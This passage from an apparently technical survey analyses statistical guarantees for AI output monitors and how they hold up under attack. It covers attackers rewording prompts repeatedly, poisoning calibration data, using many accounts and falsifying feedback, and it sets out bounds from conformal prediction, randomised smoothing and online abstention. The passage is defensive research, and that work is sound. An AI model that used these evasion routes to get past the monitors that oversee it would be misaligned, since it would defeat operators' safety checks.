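The procedure then estimates the risk of every candidate policy and adds a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate among them. To find this margin, it multiplies each example's contribution to the estimates by random numbers many times and records how far the estimates move. The system may deploy any policy whose estimate plus margin is at most α. If none qualifies, it returns to a safe policy. As the number of rounds grows, the chance of deploying a policy that breaks the limit falls to δ or below. Unlike the exact binomial test, this guarantee is asymptotic, with no stated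 error for a given number of examples. It assumes a fixed, finite list of candidate policies.

In one experiment, a model answers questions from SafetyBench, a safety benchmark, and may refuse, much like a gated language model. The error limit is 10% of the questions it answers. The method met this limit in at least 80% of 200 calibration histories, as its confidence level requires, and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. The successive models were checkpoints from a fixed training run, so the shift between them, though large, did not depend on the data collected.

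Guo and colleagues compared the methods on medical answers over 1,000 random splits, with no shift in the data. The earlier rule by Prinster and colleagues was less cautious but did not keep the share of false claims within the limit often enough for 80% confidence. Learn then Test did, but it removed many more true claims than the new method. Its guarantee holds for a finite sample, so an operator with independent data and no shift gets a stronger guarantee in exchange for losing those claims.

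## When users try to defeat the monitor

Prompts ordinarily shift for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as a new product bringing in new customers. But an attacker changes a prompt because the monitor rejected the last one, and may keep changing it until a draft gets through. The monitor's past error rate is then a poor guide to its error rate on the attacker's next prompt.

In the running example, the monitor accepts 20% of wrong drafts on average over ordinary prompts. It may accept nearly all wrong drafts when a prompt is phrased in some unusual way, and an attacker who finds such a phrasing can reuse or share it. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 generally found that monitors miss more attacks when the attacker can adapt to them than on fixed test sets.

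### Which guarantees survive an attack

A limit on false alarms usually still holds under attack, because it concerns only harmless drafts. If ordinary users keep sending the same kinds of prompts and the operator doesn't change the generator or the threshold, the monitor interrupts those users as rarely as before, however many attackers there are.

A guaranteed limit on missed detections no longer applies when users try to defeat the monitor. Suppose a monitor caught all 59 harmful drafts in a calibration set. We can then be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of harmful drafts from the same source, but an attacker's drafts come from a different source.

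Attackers can also weaken the monitor by getting attacks into its calibration data. With 59 safe examples and a 5% limit on false alarms, the operator must set the threshold at the most suspicious score among them. If one of the 59 is an attack that a reviewer mistook for a harmless request, its score may become the threshold. The monitor will then raise very few false alarms, so the guarantee holds, but it may also miss most attacks.

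### How few attackers it takes

Attackers can bring about the worst case from the previous section, in which the system always releases a wrong or harmful output for a small share of prompts. Suppose that this share is ε and the other prompts behave as before. In the running example,

released risk = (0.04·(1 − ε) + ε) / (0.76·(1 − ε) + ε).

| Attackers' share of prompts | Outputs released per 1,000 prompts | Wrong outputs | Released risk |
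|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 762 | 50 | 6.5% |
| 5% | 772 | 88 | 11.4% |
| 10% | 784 | 136 | 17.3% |

The system's released risk exceeds its 6% limit once attackers send about 0.6% of prompts. A monitor that made fewer mistakes on ordinary prompts would raise this threshold, but not to 5%. If attackers sent 5% of prompts, the released risk would be 6.2% even if the monitor made no mistakes on ordinary prompts, because the generator produces too few correct drafts to dilute the attackers' outputs.

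The average can also stay low while attackers do serious harm. If a service receives a million prompts a day and ten of them obtain instructions for making a weapon, released risk rises by about 0.001 percentage points. Random audits would almost certainly miss a change this small. For harm this severe, the operator needs to know how likely a determined attacker is to succeed even once.

### Repeated attempts

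If the monitor misses each harmful draft with probability m, and K attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − m)^K.

| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

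To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 100 attempts, the monitor's miss rate has to be below about one in 1,950. Certifying that with 95% confidence would require testing the monitor on about 5,800 harmful drafts without a miss, and those drafts would have to be like the ones the attacker will produce.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same text again achieves little if the generator writes the same draft and the monitor gives it the same score, so the formula can overstate the attacker's chances. The formula understates those chances if the attacker learns from each rejection. If the chance of success rises from 5% on the first attempt to 10% on the second and 20% on the third, the attacker succeeds within three attempts 32% of the time, compared with 14% at a constant 5%.

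The operator could suspend any account that sets off three alarms, but this works only if the false-alarm rate is much lower than in the running example. There, the monitor rejects 10% of correct drafts, so an ordinary user would reach three alarms after about 30 correct drafts. Suspension also doesn't stop someone with many accounts. Twenty accounts allow at least 60 attempts, which gives a 45% chance of success even at a 1% miss rate.

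### Guarantees against a known set of changes

Some guarantees hold against an attacker who can change the input only in certain ways. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that small deliberate changes to an input can break the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. They proposed a robust version, which others have since developed.

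Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, write B(x) for the set of all permitted changes to an input x. For images, this might be every image within a certain distance of the original. The robust prediction set C must satisfy

P( C(x̃) contains the right answer for every x̃ in B(x) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The robust method assumes that the calibration data are clean and that the attacker changes only new inputs. The ordinary prediction set for the original input contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the attacker makes any permitted change to that input, the robust method's set for the changed input still includes every answer in the ordinary set, so it also contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

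The same idea can limit missed detections. Suppose a monitor gives more dangerous requests higher scores, and no permitted change can lower a score by more than 0.2. The operator subtracts 0.2 from the score of every harmful calibration request and uses these reduced scores to set the threshold. An attacker can't push the next harmful request below its own reduced score, so the limit on missed detections holds for every permitted change. If this lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, every harmless request that scores between those values becomes a false alarm.

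The operator can't test every permitted change to see how far it moves the score, so most methods use randomised smoothing, which scores many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the results. For text, the operator can make these copies by deleting tokens at random. If each token is deleted with probability 90% and an attacker has replaced three tokens, all three replacements are missing from 73% of copies (0.9³). Those copies could equally have come from the original text, so the replacements can change the classifier's verdict on at most 27% of copies. If the classifier calls 80% of copies of the original harmful, it will still call at least 53% harmful after the attack, and a majority vote will flag the text. With four replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 46%, which is no longer a majority.

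*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by deleting more tokens from longer texts. Its certificates cover edit distance, the number of tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. On reviews, emails and news articles, the median number of altered texts that a certificate covered was up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods. In a text of a few hundred tokens, 30 orders of magnitude amount to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million. Certifying a text also requires classifying 4,000 shortened copies of it, which removes the advantage of a monitor that needs little compute.

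*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applies smoothing to a safety filter that reads text and images together. The resulting certificate covers limited changes to the image combined with a limited number of altered tokens. Smoothing also makes the filter less accurate on unaltered inputs.

These certificates cover only changes to the monitor's input. If the monitor scores drafts, changing three tokens in the prompt may cause the generator to write a draft far outside the permitted set.

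### Why rewordings are hard to cover

Attackers can also reword the whole request. To cover this, the operator would have to define the set of all texts with the same meaning, and edit distance does that poorly. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city serves as France's capital?" mean the same thing but are six one-word changes apart, while replacing "France" with "Finland" takes one change and produces a different question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

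Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of texts. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models differ in which texts they represent as close in meaning, especially in specialised fields. A certificate based on one model's embeddings could therefore miss rewordings that a person would consider equivalent. A distance large enough to include those rewordings might also include harmless requests, which the monitor would then have to reject.

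A guarantee is possible if the rewordings are random. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, score a question by averaging a small classifier's predictions over several paraphrases. They prove that calibration on original questions remains valid for reworded ones if rewording a question twice gives the same distribution of texts as rewording it once. In their tests on multiple-choice questions, a language model reworded only the test questions. With Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, their prediction sets contained the right answer 92.1% of the time, above the 90% target. A comparison method's sets contained it 84.8% of the time.

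An attacker can search for rewordings that get past the monitor. If one rewording in 20 does, a random rewording succeeds 5% of the time, but an attacker who can test rewordings needs only about 20 attempts on average to find one. Xin and colleagues also offer a more cautious score that uses the worst result among the paraphrases. However, the system generated those paraphrases itself, and the attacker's wording may be worse than any of them.

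### Learning the threshold during an attack

An operator can adjust the threshold as results come in instead of restricting the attacker's prompts. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proposes ExAUL, which limits average released risk even if an attacker chooses every prompt. Adaptive conformal inference also makes no assumption about the prompts, but it limits the released-and-wrong rate instead.

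In each round, the attacker picks a question, knowing all the system's earlier decisions but not the threshold for this round. ExAUL draws that threshold at random from a list and releases the answer if the answer's score is at or above it. After a release, the user gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. ExAUL then makes thresholds with low past losses more likely to be drawn.

The losses depend on a weight λ, which Lee and colleagues set to the square root of T, the number of prompts. The last column shows the losses for 10,000 prompts and a 6% target.

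| Outcome | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer released | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | (1 + λα) / (1 + λ) | 0.069 |
| Wrong answer released | λ / (1 + λ) | 0.990 |

Regret is the difference between ExAUL's total loss and that of the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight. A small regret implies a limit on released risk because one of the thresholds always abstains. If ExAUL releases R answers, of which W are wrong, comparing its loss with that of constant abstention gives

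λW + (T − R)(1 + λα) ≤ T(1 + λα) + (1 + λ)·regret.

Rearranging,

W − αR ≤ R/λ + (1 + 1/λ)·regret.

The left side is the number of wrong answers beyond what the target allows. With λ = √T, the first term on the right is at most √T. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a fixed list of thresholds, regret also grows no faster than √T with high probability. The excess as a share of all prompts therefore shrinks like 1/√T.

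Regret stays this low partly because each result gives information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.7 turns out to be wrong, ExAUL would have released it at every threshold up to 0.7. If ExAUL abstains, it would also have abstained at every threshold above the answer's score. With 1,000 thresholds, if ExAUL learned only about the threshold it drew, the regret bound would be about 32 times as large.

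Even so, the guarantee is loose until the system has handled many prompts. With 1,000 thresholds, 95% confidence and a release rate of 76%, it allows released risk to exceed the target by up to 14 percentage points after 15,000 prompts. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 2.8 million prompts.

In experiments, ExAUL did much better than this bound. GPT-5.4 answered 15,000 questions while a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, tried to make the system fail. The attacker began by choosing difficult questions, which caused ExAUL to abstain more. It then used a mix of questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong with high confidence and questions that GPT-5.4 got right with low confidence. ExAUL still brought released risk below the 20% target.

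This was a fairly mild attack. The attacker picked from two public question sets and did not know how ExAUL worked or scored answers. The attacker also couldn't give false feedback on the answers, because another language model supplied the feedback. Lee and colleagues describe the setup as a realistic stand-in for an attacker, not the strongest one possible.

A score that doesn't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones can make a strict error target impractical. On one question set, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers tied at the maximum score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold could separate the wrong answers from the right ones tied with them, so any target below 14.8% pushed ExAUL towards abstaining on everything.

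The guarantee also depends on what users report. When Lee and colleagues flipped 20% of the feedback labels at random, released risk was at most 2.9 percentage points above a 20% target. An attacker who wants harmful answers can do more damage by giving each one a thumbs up, because ExAUL would count those answers as correct and become more lenient. Labels from random audits would be harder to falsify, but ExAUL requires feedback on every answer it releases.

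### Bursts of harm

As with adaptive conformal inference, a limit on the long-run average does not prevent many harmful outputs in a row. After 9,000 ordinary prompts, the system in the running example has released 6,840 answers, of which 360 are wrong. An attacker could then obtain 53 harmful answers in a row before released risk passed 6%. An attacker can also make room for harmful answers by asking easy questions first, since every 1,000 correct answers leave room for 63 harmful ones. ExAUL's bound allows further errors beyond these.

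ExAUL would start to raise its threshold during such a burst, but it counts losses since the beginning of the stream, so a long record of few losses can slow its response. The delay may be acceptable for wrong answers to trivia questions, since later correct answers can roughly offset them, but they can't undo the release of dangerous instructions.

ExAUL's limit also applies only to the stream as a whole, not to each kind of question. In tests with a 10% target and a mix of two question sets, released risk was 16–21% on the harder set and 5–7% on the easier one. When 80% of the questions came from the harder set, GPT-5.4's overall released risk reached 13.8% after 60,000 questions.

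### Abstaining on injected inputs

Another line of research bounds the total number of mistakes, and therefore how many can occur in a burst. A classifier labels each input, for example as harmful or harmless, or abstains. Some inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an attacker injects any number of others. The classifier is never told which inputs were injected. Every wrong label counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the classifier only if the input came from the distribution.

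To see why abstaining without penalty helps, suppose requests are harmful exactly when their score exceeds an unknown cut-off. The classifier has seen a harmless request at 0.4 and a harmful one at 0.6, so the cut-off lies between them. An attacker can keep sending requests from this gap, and a classifier that had to label each one could keep making mistakes indefinitely. If ordinary requests rarely fall in the gap, the classifier can abstain there and still label most ordinary requests.

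Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake–Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extend this idea to more complex rules. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a cut-off on a single score and p + 1 for a linear probe that reads p activations. If the classifier knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it makes at most

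d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

mistakes on T inputs, and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average. For a single score and a million inputs, this is 48 mistakes, however many inputs the attacker injects.

The classifier tracks all rules that fit the labels so far and uses a number to measure the remaining uncertainty. It abstains when this number would stay large whichever label is right. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake reduces the number by at least a quarter. The number starts below (1 + T)^d and never falls below one, which limits how many mistakes the classifier can make.

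These bounds require some rule in the family to label every input correctly, including the attacker's. For linear probes, this means one must make no mistakes at all, but real probes make mistakes even on ordinary data. The bound also rises to about 48,000 mistakes per million inputs for a probe that reads 1,000 activations.

Operators don't know the exact distribution of their ordinary traffic either, and without that knowledge the classifier has to trade mistakes against abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable even for some families with a VC dimension of 1. For any classifier using such a family, some attack over a million inputs causes, on average, at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 abstentions on ordinary inputs. The attacker can fix all the injected inputs in advance.

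Yu and Blanchard leave open whether comparable guarantees are possible for every family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension when attackers adapt and the distribution is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues prove guarantees for some families, including linear classifiers, but their mistake bound contains a term that grows with p⁵, where p is the number of activations. With 1,000 activations, p⁵ is 10¹⁵, far more than the number of prompts any service receives, so the bound does not limit mistakes in practice.

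*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption of a perfect rule. Its result covers linear classifiers and some neural networks, even when the attacker adapts and chooses any labels. In exchange, the result limits only how many more mistakes the classifier makes than the best fixed rule in the family. If attackers send 50,000 of a million prompts and even the best linear probe mislabels all of them, the bound allows at least 50,000 mistakes.
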